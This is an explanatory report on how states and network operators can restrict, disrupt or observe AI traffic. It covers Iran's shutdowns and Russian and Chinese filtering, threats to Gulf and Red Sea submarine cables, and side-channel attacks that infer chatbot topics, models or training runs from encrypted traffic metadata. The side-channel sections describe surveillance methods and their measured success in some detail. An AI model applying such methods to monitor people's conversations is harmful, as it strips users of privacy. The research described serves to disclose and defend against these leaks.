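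Kentik's figure reached about 60 percent by May 28 and was still near that level in late June. Iran's data centers had not recovered their earlier access to the global internet either. Filterwatch's *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that the authorities wanted to know who bought each server, which services the buyer used, and from which addresses. These were general data centers, not known AI clusters, but a company running an AI application on such a server would depend on the same connection to send requests to a foreign model.

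The restrictions may last. Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of the council that sets Iran's internet policy, said in May that Chinese equipment for permanent throttling was already in the country, according to *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access*.

### Could Iranians reach AI services?

The evidence is thin, and access changed several times during the year. In late January, Filterwatch (2026) listed ChatGPT and the software-development site GitHub among the foreign services on the public whitelist, along with Google, Gmail and PlayStation. The government was therefore willing to let ordinary users reach a foreign chatbot while blocking most foreign news and social media.

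That changed with the second cut. *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026) reports that ordinary people had lost access to GitHub, Google Search, Wikipedia and Microsoft's services. It does not mention ChatGPT, but a chatbot hosted abroad would have been just as hard to reach without special access. *Shargh* wrote in May that Iranian developers were increasingly unable to use AI coding tools reliably. *Censorship detected in Iran* (Voidly, 2026) reports that two out of two tests on May 10 found DNS interference with one of ChatGPT's addresses. Two tests are too few to show how widespread the interference was, but the result fits the other reports.

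Some approved businesses may have kept access to foreign AI models while the public was offline. Saremifar (2026), in *The New Map of Tiered Internet Access in Iran*, examined a list of Internet Pro categories and found a business category that opened tunneling protocols instead of particular apps. Saremifar infers that this category was for corporate networks, foreign servers, cloud services and APIs.

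The cost of data was probably not the main obstacle for text chat. Factnameh reports black-market prices of up to $20 per gigabyte. A streamed answer of 800 tokens takes about 350 kilobytes, so a gigabyte would hold roughly 2,800 answers at less than a cent each. But people first had to find a working connection and pay for it, in a country where the minimum wage is about $90 a month. After access partially returned, unstable connections could still interrupt a streamed answer, and the limits on UDP would have been a particular problem for voice assistants.

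In October 2026, Iranians who opened the ChatGPT app received a message that their country was not supported, according to Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026). American AI companies had excluded Iran from the start because of sanctions, but Iran's communications ministry had been using technical workarounds that let people use the app. These appeared to have stopped working. An AI company can thus refuse a country's users without controlling any of the network links they use, and their government may try to restore their access.

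### Russia puts the filter inside the carriers

Russia has many more international connections than Iran, so a single gateway would be harder to use. A 2019 law instead requires carriers to install state-supplied DPI equipment in their networks. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, controls this equipment centrally and can block or slow a service without asking each carrier to act.

In 2018 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram by its IP addresses. Telegram kept moving to new ones at Amazon and Google, and the regulator blocked millions of addresses, which disrupted unrelated businesses while Telegram mostly kept working. Roskomnadzor gave up in 2020. Deep packet inspection (DPI) later allowed it to target the app's traffic instead. It restricted voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025 and began slowing Telegram more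 generally in February 2026.

DPI can also misidentify traffic. When Roskomnadzor throttled Twitter in 2021, its filter matched "t.co", the domain of Twitter's link shortener. The same characters appear in microsoft.com and reddit.com, so the filter slowed those sites too. A similar error in a rule against one AI company could affect other services, especially those on the same content delivery network.

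Throttling alone would do little to stop people from using a text chatbot, but Russia can also block everything except approved services. During mobile internet shutdowns, which officials justify as a defense against drones, carriers have kept a whitelist of domestic services available. Under such a rule, people could still use a Russian chatbot on the list but would lose access to foreign ones.

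A Russian AI bill drafted in March 2026 could have restricted foreign AI models. The June version was softer, and the law passed in July. If the state later adopted such a restriction, the deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment already installed in carriers' networks could enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic already do not serve Russia, so many Russians who use their models must bypass the companies' restrictions as well as any the state imposes.

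### China's filter is permanent

China has filtered its international traffic for more than two decades with the Great Firewall. Like Iran's filter, it returns false DNS answers and breaks connections to forbidden sites, but it does so constantly and usually leaves the rest of the internet working. It blocks ChatGPT, and in 2023 it began blocking Hugging Face, an American site where developers download open-weight models.

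OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either, and in July 2024 it began to block API requests from there. An ordinary Chinese user therefore has to get past both the national firewall and OpenAI's own block. A VPN may get around both, but only if the firewall has not yet blocked it and OpenAI does not recognize and refuse its address.

People in China can still use AI despite these restrictions, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and others run their models inside the firewall. Chinese developers have also set up domestic sites that copy open-weight models from Hugging Face. The firewall influences which models the public uses but has little effect on training inside China. Businesses that need foreign connections can lease approved private lines from the state carriers, an arrangement similar to Iran's category for businesses.

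Even a mature filter can cause a wide outage. On August 20, 2025, China's Great Firewall disrupted connections on port 443, which encrypted websites normally use, for about 74 minutes. This affected traffic between China and the rest of the world regardless of the website, so anyone in China using a model abroad through an ordinary encrypted connection could have lost access. The government did not explain the incident, which may have been an error or a test.

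### Has anyone cut an AI cluster's own links?

No carrier or state has publicly acknowledged cutting or slowing AI training or inference traffic, and there is no well-documented case of it. The restrictions on Iran's data centers come closest, but they applied to ordinary hosting and connections abroad. The drone strikes on AWS in March 2026 were a different kind of attack because, according to Cloudflare, they physically damaged the data centers.

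Someone could have cut such a link without the public finding out. AI companies rarely report when a private link fails, and an operator with a second route might treat a deliberate cut as routine maintenance. A long interruption of a large training run would be harder to hide, but the company might still not disclose the cause.

States have had little reason so far to stop a training cluster by cutting its network links. A government that wants to stop a cluster on its own territory can order the operator to shut it down or cut its electricity. A foreign government usually controls none of the links between the cluster's sites. Carriers would be cutting off some of their largest customers. The shutdowns in Iran are good evidence of how a state can keep its public from reaching AI models, but almost none of how a deliberate cut would affect a large training run.

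## What happens when a cable is damaged and a state can block its repair?

When a single submarine cable breaks, other routes usually absorb its traffic and users notice little. The damage becomes serious when several cables break close together or stay broken for months. A coastal state can delay repairs that long by refusing the repair ship a permit or by making the area too dangerous for its crew. In 2026 Iran, which had already cut its own population off from the global internet, threatened the cables that serve its neighbors through the Strait of Hormuz.

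### How cables fail and how crews repair them

Ships' anchors and fishing gear cause most cable damage. The International Cable Protection Committee's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) counts about 500 cable systems worldwide and 150 to 200 faults a year. Accidental human activity causes 70 to 80 percent of the faults, and natural hazards and equipment failures cause most of the rest. The committee, an industry body, attributes less than 1 percent to deliberate damage. It believes there has been no verified sabotage by a state since the Second World War, but it does not investigate causes.

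The number of faults has stayed about the same since 2014, while total cable length has grown from 1 million to about 1.7 million kilometers. Faults per kilometer have therefore fallen by roughly 40 percent, which the committee attributes to better burial and route planning.

Scientific American's *Iran's cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet* describes a typical repair. The crew finds the break, retrieves the damaged section with a remotely operated vehicle, splices in a replacement, tests the line and lays it back down. In peacetime this usually takes two to three weeks, according to *Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs Pause as Iran Demands 'Protection Fees'* by Windward, an Israeli company that sells ship-tracking services. The ship has to hold its position for days during the work, which makes it an easy target. If the fault lies in a country's territorial waters, the ship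 also needs that government's permission to enter, and getting it can take a month or more.

A simple formula shows why the length of repairs matters so much:

cables out of service at any time = faults per year × average repair time in years

With 200 faults a year and three weeks per repair, about 12 cables are out of service at any moment, if each fault affects a different cable. If every repair took six months, the same number of faults would put 100 cables out of service, a fifth of the world's systems.

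Only about 60 ships worldwide lay and maintain cables, and fewer than 20 of them are dedicated to repair. Nearly two thirds of the maintenance fleet will be close to the end of its service life by 2040. Mike Constable, a consultant quoted by Scientific American, said owners spend $4 billion to $5 billion a year on the industry but almost nothing on maintenance ships. He also thought they could use the existing ships better, since a couple of those in the Pacific make only two repairs a year.

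### The Red Sea cuts of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen attacked a cargo ship in the Red Sea. The crippled ship dragged its anchor for two weeks before it sank, damaging three cables. Mauldin (2026), in *Navigating Hostile Waters*, reports that the repairs took six months. Companies and governments had to work out whether a repair ship could enter the area safely and legally.

Four more cables failed in September 2025. Fortune's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (2025) reports that NetBlocks blamed faults near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, for slower connections in several countries, including India and Pakistan. Experts thought the cause was probably an accident. Three of the cables took five months to repair, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

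Microsoft warned customers of Azure, its cloud service, to expect higher latency on traffic that had crossed the Middle East. It rerouted that traffic, so the service slowed down but did not stop. Microsoft gave no figure for the delay in its warning, but the extra distance allows a rough estimate. The sea route from India to northern Europe around southern Africa is about 8,000 kilometers longer than the one through the Red Sea, which adds about 80 milliseconds to a round trip, before any congestion. A delay of that size matters more for voice than for text chat.

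### The Hormuz dispute

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, connects the Persian Gulf to the Gulf of Oman. The war that began on February 28 had affected cable work there before Iran made any demands. In March, Alcatel Submarine Networks, a large French cable-laying company, declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from fulfilling its contract to lay the Gulf section of 2Africa, a cable whose investors include Meta. Total Telecom's *War in Iran sees 2Africa's Pearls extension paused* reports that the laying ship was stranded in the Saudi port of Dammam. Most of the cable was already on the seabed, but the final five kilometers to the beach were missing, according to The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026).

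The first warning about existing cables came in late April, two weeks into a ceasefire. bne IntelliNews' *The Strait of Hormuz is also a digital chokepoint* describes an Iranian report that drew attention to the cloud and data-center infrastructure concentrated in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The report also pointed out that the Gulf Arab states depend on submarine cables far more than Iran does.

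On May 9 the military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari announced that Iran would charge fees for internet cables. Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), set out three demands the same day, as Iran International reported:

1. Foreign companies would pay for an initial license and renew it every year.
2. Large technology companies would operate under Iranian law.
3. Iranian companies would have the exclusive right to maintain and repair the cables.

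Tasnim named Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Kamiar (2026) reports in *Iran eyes fees on Hormuz internet cables as new lever* that IRGC-linked media also suggested monitoring the traffic, and that a member of parliament put the possible revenue at up to $15 billion. That figure is hard to believe, because Egypt, which hosts many of the cables between Europe and Asia, earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year from them. Windward puts the cost of a transoceanic cable at $300 million to $1 billion, so owners could build several new ones for $15 billion. Salem and Tamimi point out in *Iran eyes a new source of power* that US sanctions would also forbid the American companies to pay.

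The third demand, a monopoly on repairs, matters most because it would let Iran decide how long a cable stayed broken. As of May 20, however, the fee plan was still only rhetoric, according to Alhurra's *Iran's New Threat in Hormuz*.

### Did repairs stop?

In May, Windward's post *Alcatel Pauses Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs as Iran Demands 'Protection Fees'* originally said that Alcatel had issued force majeure notices and that repair crews had effectively paused. The National, a UAE newspaper, repeated Windward's claim that Zolfaghari's announcement had prompted the pause, but Alcatel had not replied to the newspaper's questions. A later version of Windward's post refers only to "major cable-laying operators", without naming Alcatel.

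The force majeure notice that other outlets documented came in March, two months before Zolfaghari's announcement, and concerned laying a new cable. Windward may have mistaken it for a pause in repairs, or may have known of separate notices. The evidence for a pause in repairs is therefore weak, and the evidence that Iran's demand for fees caused one is even weaker.

Repair capacity was low in any case. The UAE company e-Marine repairs cables in the Gulf with five ships, but Mauldin found in March that only one of them was in the Gulf. If the Strait of Hormuz closed to the other four, that ship would have to make every repair from Kuwait to the UAE.

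### From fees to threats of attack

Iranian hardliners' language became more violent over the summer. In mid-August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the IRGC had plans to sabotage the cables, and soon afterwards the managing editor of the newspaper *Kayhan* called for disrupting or cutting them. The Jerusalem Post's *IRGC should sever international fiber-optic cables, Iran media demands* relays an unnamed American source's unconfirmed claim that US strikes on September 1 were a preemptive response to Iranian attacks on cables.

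On October 21 an IRGC official, Yadollah Javani, said Iran could target seven cables under the strait if anyone attacked its infrastructure. Two days later, two senior security officials told Reuters that Iran had drawn up detailed plans to hit undersea cables in the Gulf. One said Iran would also try to prolong the disruption by preventing repairs, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Another senior official, Mohsen Rezaei, had warned that month that data centers and AI facilities linked to the United States could be targets.

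Windward then tracked four ships that slowed, circled or switched off their tracking signals near cables in the Gulf of Oman. Three were oil tankers under US sanctions, and the fourth was a small Iranian fishing boat. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables* reports that Windward thinks the crews might have been mapping the cables or placing explosives. Ship tracks alone cannot prove either, and Windward sells a service for detecting such behavior. By early November, neither the threats nor the ship movements had led to a confirmed Iranian attack on a cable.

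### Which cables pass through Iranian waters?

The International Cable Protection Committee counts five active cables through the strait. The Jerusalem Post, citing TeleGeography, reports six, and Iranian officials say there are seven. The best known are a branch of Asia-Africa-Europe 1 (AAE-1), FALCON and the Gulf Bridge International (GBI) system.

Reports disagree about where these cables lie. In March, Mauldin of TeleGeography wrote that companies had laid all the cables through Omani waters because of long-standing problems with Iran, but in May he told CNN that FALCON and GBI run through Iranian territorial waters. Noon Post's *A Digital Artery in a Minefield* (2026) cites experts who said that none of the cables end on Iranian soil, but the International Cable Protection Committee says two of them do.

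These statements are mostly consistent if all the cables keep to the Omani side of the strait itself and two of them have branches that land in Iran. Any cable that lands in Iran has to cross Iran's territorial sea. Arab News' *Hormuz submarine cables face Iran threat* (2026) lists Iran among the countries that FALCON and Gulf Bridge connect, which supports this explanation. The claim that no cable ends in Iran would then be wrong. Nobody has published the exact routes, which the owners keep confidential.

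Cables through the strait carry less than 1 percent of the world's international bandwidth. Traffic between Asia and Europe on AAE-1 doesn't use the Gulf branch, so cutting that branch would leave the main cable working. Higher figures in the press often describe the Red Sea, and even those vary widely. Mauldin, whose figures come from a company in the business of measuring capacity and demand, puts the Red Sea's share at about 3 percent of international demand and 10 percent of traffic between world regions. The law firm Steptoe says, without explaining where its figure comes from, that 17 percent of all data traffic passes through the Bab al-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea.

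### What the law of the sea allows

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a state claim a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles. The Strait of Hormuz is less than 24 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, so Iranian and Omani waters can cover its full width there. Iran claims "absolute sovereignty" over the seabed in its part of the strait. Article 79 of the convention gives this claim some support, because it preserves a coastal state's right to set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea.

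This right would not extend to cables in Omani waters, where a repair ship needs Oman's permission rather than Iran's. Irini Papanicolopulu, a professor of international law at SOAS University of London, told CNN that Iran has to respect the contract made when the owners laid an existing cable on its side. Iran has more freedom to set terms for new cables. According to Eric Lavault, a former French naval officer, a coastal state normally cannot object to a cable in its exclusive economic zone, which lies beyond the territorial sea and reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast.

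Kamiar's further claim that the right of transit passage through straits protects communications as well as shipping is doubtful. The convention defines transit passage as continuous navigation or overflight, which fits a ship sailing through much better than a cable on the seabed or a repair ship that stays in one place for a week.

Iranian media cite Egypt's fees as a precedent, but the Suez Canal is an artificial waterway on Egyptian land, while Hormuz is a natural strait governed by different rules. Iran has signed but not ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, though many lawyers consider its main rules binding on every state as customary law. The United States has not ratified the convention either, which makes it awkward for it to insist that others follow the text.

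Iran's legal claim is strongest for the two cables that probably land on its own coast, but Iran would also lose the most if those cables were cut. Its boats and drones can reach the Omani side whether or not the law allows it.

### What the threat means for AI data centers in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the UAE want to sell computing power to customers abroad. The planned Stargate campus in the UAE would have five gigawatts of capacity. Steptoe argues that such exports depend completely on the Gulf's submarine cables, but Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which have the largest plans, are the least exposed to disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. Most of the UAE's submarine cables land outside the strait, at Fujairah on the Gulf of Oman. Saudi Arabia gets most of its bandwidth through the Red Sea, so it is more exposed to the Houthis than to a cut in Hormuz.

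Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait have fewer submarine routes. According to Mauldin, all three have land connections to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait has another to Iraq, but these may not have enough capacity for all the traffic if the cables fail. His account contradicts the Jerusalem Post, which says that these three countries and Iraq depend entirely on cables through the strait.

The effect on a data center would depend on what it was running. A training run inside one campus would continue. If the operator gave text traffic priority, a crowded land route could still carry the 352 Gbps needed to stream text to a million users. Video services and transfers of large training datasets would be harder to keep running, and synchronous training with a site abroad would be the hardest.

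An American company could serve its foreign users from another region if it had spare chips there. That would not help the owner of a Gulf data center, who loses money when the customer moves. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute in Washington thinks Iran wants this fear to make Gulf governments and company executives press the United States for restraint, and if so, the threat can work without anyone cutting a cable.

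An attacker who wanted to stop these data centers also has better targets than cables on the seabed. Constable points out that drones can reach the landing stations where cables come ashore, and that Iran could hit those without necessarily damaging its own connections. Redundant cables do not protect against direct strikes on data centers, such as the March strikes on AWS.

### Overland fiber and satellites

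Land cables can replace lost submarine capacity, but satellites mostly cannot. The 2Africa submarine cable is designed with 16 fiber pairs that carry up to 21 Tbps each. Steptoe gives 144 pairs as the maximum for a land cable, though US carriers already install cables with several times as many. *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026) compares the capacity of SpaceX's whole fleet with that of one modern submarine cable, which carries more than 500 Tbps.

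| Route | Approximate capacity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2Africa submarine cable | 336 Tbps | Repairs need ships and often permits |
| Land cable with 144 pairs, at the same rate per pair | About 3,000 Tbps | Crosses several countries and is easy to reach |
| All 7,000 SpaceX satellites in orbit in 2025 | Less than 500 Tbps together | Capacity is spread around the world |

Each satellite has an average capacity of less than 71 Gbps, so text for a million simultaneous users would need the full capacity of at least five satellites. That may be practical for a government's most important services, but not for a region's data centers. Satellites also depend on ground stations with their own fiber connections.

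Several companies are planning land routes. Saudi Arabia's stc Group is investing $800 million to revive a link through Syria that was lost in the civil war. Iraqi and Emirati companies have pledged $700 million for WorldLink, which would still run under the Gulf from the UAE to Iraq before continuing over land to Turkey. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on submarine and land connections across the Middle East by 2030.

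Land cables also fail, though crews can reach them by truck. On July 2, 2019, Google traced problems in its cloud network to physical damage to several fiber bundles serving its us-east1 region in South Carolina. Google moved traffic away from the region while crews made repairs. Having more than one bundle did not prevent the problems, because several were damaged at the same time.

### What the loss of cables costs

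*Digital Chokepoints*, a paper for a US National Bureau of Economic Research conference, is the most systematic attempt to measure this. Porcellacchia and colleagues built a database of every known international submarine telecommunications cable from 1850 to 2025 and combined it with 2023 data on capacity and traffic to reconstruct how data move around the world.

In their model, carriers send each flow of data along the cheapest path, and a busy path becomes slower. The researchers remove a set of cables and let the model reroute everything. Traffic from the lost cables takes longer paths and also slows down the traffic already there. The economic cost comes from these delays, because firms in the model need data from distant places to produce their goods:

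a country's vulnerability = its economic welfare with all cables − its welfare after the cut

To test the model, the researchers compared its results with actual cable lengths, network delays, recorded data paths and the prices of leased lines.

In the model, removing any single cable causes almost no loss. Cutting 15 cables in the English Channel or off the US East Coast would disrupt 20 to 25 percent of global data flows, although much of that traffic could take another route. Islands fare worst. Cutting all 14 of Taiwan's international cables would cause severe losses even if Taiwan had access to Starlink, which it lacks.

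The researchers also simulate a state that denies others the use of its cables. About 70 percent of global data flows cross at least one US-owned cable. An American embargo would do the most harm in Central and South America, where alternatives are scarcest. China has less of this power over its neighbors because they have more alternatives.

Estimates for particular incidents are much rougher. Steptoe cites a figure of $3.5 billion for the 2024 Red Sea damage. It also cites an Emirati research center's estimate that India's internet services sector could lose $920 million if damage in Hormuz stopped service to India for 24 hours. A complete halt is very unlikely because so little of the world's traffic passes through the strait. The Red Sea figure is more plausible because it refers to actual damage that lasted for months, though Steptoe doesn't explain the calculation.

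## What can a network operator learn from encrypted AI traffic?

An operator that carries encrypted AI traffic can see which addresses communicate, when, how much data they exchange and in what rhythm, but it usually can't read the content. In laboratory tests, researchers have used such metadata to guess the subject of chatbot conversations, often with high accuracy. On a link between data centers, the same kind of metadata would probably reveal a synchronous training run, though this conclusion rests mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

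### Why streamed answers leak information

Chat services protect their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for websites. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain that TLS hides the content of a message but almost preserves its length:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

When a chat service streams its answers one token at a time, a network operator can learn the length of every token, because encryption alone does not hide the size of each message. Message size reveals little when a server sends a long document in one piece.

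*NetEcho* shows how to do the subtraction for DeepSeek. An 804-byte message from the company's API contains three tokens, each with 264 bytes of metadata, which leaves 12 characters of text. DeepSeek's web chatbot sends one token per packet with 102 bytes of metadata, so an observer can learn the length of each token. The word "severability" would appear as five characters followed by seven, because DeepSeek's model splits it into "sever" and "ability".

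An operator can learn more from the timing of the traffic. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. More drafted tokens pass the check when the text is predictable, so the size of each burst of tokens depends on what the model is writing. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the results of an experiment that used these bursts to identify a user's prompt from a known set. Even when the models varied their answers considerably, the attack succeeded 24 to 99.6 percent of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

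### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

Roy Weiss and colleagues demonstrated the first well-known attack of this kind in 2024. They extracted the sequence of token lengths from encrypted answers and trained a language model to write plausible sentences with matching token lengths. They tested the method on GPT-4 and deciphered answers from four OpenAI and Microsoft services. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the attack reconstructed 27 percent of answers and identified the topic of 53 percent. These figures don't measure how many false alarms an observer would get when searching ordinary traffic for one rare subject.

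Cloudflare responded in March 2024 by adding text of random length to each token. OpenAI later began varying the number of tokens in each packet from its API, so the original method no longer worked on that traffic. Both changes hid the lengths of individual tokens but left the timing and broader pattern of packet sizes visible.

### Searching for one topic

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether that remaining pattern could identify conversations about a chosen subject. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained software to recognize the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers, and tested it on wordings not used in training.

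The attack's main score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of target conversations found). The attack scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models, including several from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. It scored 91 percent on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 82 to 84 percent on Google's Gemini models and 71 to 78 percent on Amazon's Nova models. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

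A real observer would face far more unrelated conversations than the test included. The researchers therefore projected the results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering:

precision = recall ÷ (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate)

For 17 models, projected precision was 100 percent at 20 percent recall. At those rates, an observer would miss four out of five target conversations but raise no false alarms.

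That projection is fragile because each test included only about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, judging by the published percentages. A precision of 100 percent means none of them triggered an alarm. If one had, the formula would give 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, and precision at 20 percent recall would fall to about 4.5 percent. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative interpretation.

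The experiment is good evidence that encrypted answers reveal their topic, but much weaker evidence that a carrier could search millions of conversations with few errors. Police might still find a list useful if one name in 22 were correct. An observer could also raise that share by watching the same person over many conversations, but the researchers did not test this.

### What the providers' fixes left exposed

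McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or did not reply. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, OpenAI's fix sends a field of random text of varying length with each token. Microsoft and Mistral adopted the same idea.

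The researchers measured three defenses on GPT-4o-mini, a model that the defenses protected less well than most:

| Defense | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger pieces |
| Adding dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

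Microsoft considers the risk after padding too small to matter in practice, and the projections support its view despite a score of 92.9 percent. One version of GPT-4o-mini had a similar score, 93.4 percent, before any fix. At 10 percent recall, its projected precision was 2.3 percent, or about 42 false alarms for each correct one. Padding does not disguise timing, so a better attack could still change this assessment.

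An AI company's fix may also fail to protect people who use its models through other companies' apps. *NetEcho* surveyed seven common ways of deploying a model and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Many other companies build apps on these models, and their servers remove any padding the AI company added and typically send the text to the user one token at a time.

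*NetEcho* reports that software trained to sort medical conversations into ten topics was right 73 percent of the time for GPT-4o's API, 92 percent for a chatbot built for the study on a GPT model, and 98 percent for DeepSeek's own chatbot. Attempts to reconstruct both questions and answers recovered about 70 percent of the information on average. The attacker had major advantages, because the apps covered narrow medical or legal subjects and the attacker could collect examples from the same app beforehand. The paper describes OpenAI's API as unpadded, so its measurements may predate the August fix.

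### Recognizing models and agents

By 2025, researchers had also used these attacks to infer other information, such as which model a person is using or what an agent is doing. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their software identified the model 96 percent of the time. From the encrypted answer alone, it identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as writing code or summarizing a text, 67 percent of the time. In about 86 percent of cases, it identified which of ten types of task a team of agents was doing. The paper's abstract gives somewhat higher figures for all three.

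These tests were easier than real surveillance. The researchers ran small open-weight models on their own server, and their software always chose from a fixed list of possibilities, so the results don't show how often it would falsely match traffic outside the list. Small changes also reduced accuracy. Rewording the prompts lowered accuracy in identifying the model from 93 to 70 percent, and changing how the agents coordinated lowered accuracy in identifying the task from 83 to 52 percent.

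Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested how well 13 existing methods could separate malicious tasks from harmless ones using the traffic of individual agents, some of which were carrying out cyberattacks. Seven methods missed more than half of the malicious tasks, although all 13 were more than 90 percent accurate overall. Only 20 of the 209 test cases were malicious, so software that called everything harmless would also have been right 90 percent of the time.

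One of the better methods caught 17 of the 20 malicious tasks and raised 2 false alarms among the 189 harmless ones. If one task in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would produce about 12 false alarms for each correct one. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes some practical obstacles for a company that wants to monitor its own network this way. The detection method must be trained separately for each agent and provider, and its results don't reveal which program or employee was responsible.

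### What encryption hides between data centers

Operators often protect links between data centers with MACsec, a standard that encrypts each unit of data between two neighboring network devices. MACsec hides the gradients and the internal addresses of the chips exchanging them, but not the volume and timing of the data. Optical equipment that encrypts the whole signal can hide volume and timing too, because it transmits at a constant rate and fills the gaps when there is nothing to send.

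Private links that customers rent to a cloud company may be unencrypted unless the customer asks for encryption. Microsoft does not encrypt traffic on ExpressRoute, its private connection service, by default. Customers with direct physical ports can turn on MACsec encryption but have to supply their own key. Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* describes a similar option, which protects the stretch between Google's router and the customer's. TLS may still encrypt an app's requests to a model, but other data on the link, such as files the customer is copying, may be unencrypted.

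### Recognizing a training run

Measurements inside data centers show that training traffic has a distinctive pattern. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) reports that traffic from training a small image-recognition model peaked at more than 60 times its average rate, even when measured over 5-millisecond intervals. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts the predictable bursts of language-model training with the smoother but more random traffic of ordinary cloud computing.

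Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, used this rhythm to monitor a commercial training platform without access to its customers' software. Their system works from records of which machines exchanged data, when and how much:

1. It groups chips that communicate with one another, since chips in different jobs do not.
2. It separates pipeline traffic, which consists of small transfers of constant size, from the larger and more varied exchanges of data parallelism.
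3. It looks for the burst of data-parallel traffic at the end of each training step, and uses the gaps between bursts to reconstruct the timeline.

The system found 19 separate training jobs in one minute of records from 2,880 GPUs, and the customers confirmed them. It classified every connection correctly in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, and its timeline for another job was accurate to within 0.3 percent.

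The platform's operator had much better information than a carrier would, because it knew the chips' addresses and the layout of the machines. MACsec on an outside link would hide both. *FLARE* (2025) is closer to an outsider's position. It deduced a model's architecture from wireless network metadata alone during federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model. Neither experiment involved an encrypted link between two large data centers.

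Such links do now carry training traffic, according to Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster gives an idea of what an observer might see. Each link would be full for about 0.19 seconds, then nearly idle for 5 seconds, about 1.8 million times in a row. The peak would be about 27 times the average. The observer could also estimate the size of the model:

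number of parameters ≈ bits per burst ÷ bits per gradient

If each gradient takes 16 bits, a burst of 1.15 petabits implies a model with about 72 trillion parameters. A pause in the bursts would suggest that the training run had stopped, and a change in their rhythm would suggest that the developer had altered it.

In practice the rhythm would be harder to detect, because engineers overlap communication with computation, compress gradients and send other data over the same link. The routine counters on a carrier's equipment often average traffic over several minutes, which would hide a five-second rhythm, so the carrier would have to measure over shorter intervals. An owner could also fill the idle time with dummy data, at little cost on a link it has already paid for.

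Low-communication training would be much harder to recognize. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that such training can be indistinguishable from other work by its bandwidth use. With Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method, the same 72-trillion-parameter model would need only about 2.4 Tbps, and that traffic could pass for file copies or backups. The claim still needs testing, because exchanges of equal size at regular intervals might stand out on a link that carries little other traffic.

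### The taps on Google's links

In October 2013, the *Washington Post* reported the best-known case of a state watching links between data centers. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying data from private links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. The program, called MUSCULAR, operated outside the United States with the help of an unnamed telecommunications provider. It collected about 181 million new records, including metadata and content, in 30 days, according to one document.

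Google encrypted its users' connections at the time, but an NSA drawing showed that the encryption ended at the servers facing the public internet. Data traveled unencrypted between the data centers behind those servers. Google had already begun to encrypt these links and sped up the work after the disclosures. The same tap on a well-encrypted link would yield mainly metadata.

### Salt Typhoon

Outsiders can also break into a carrier. Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US authorities link to the Chinese government. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the group broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T, Verizon, Charter, Windstream and the satellite operator Viasat, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. US authorities said in November 2024 that the hackers had also copied information that police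 had requested under court orders.

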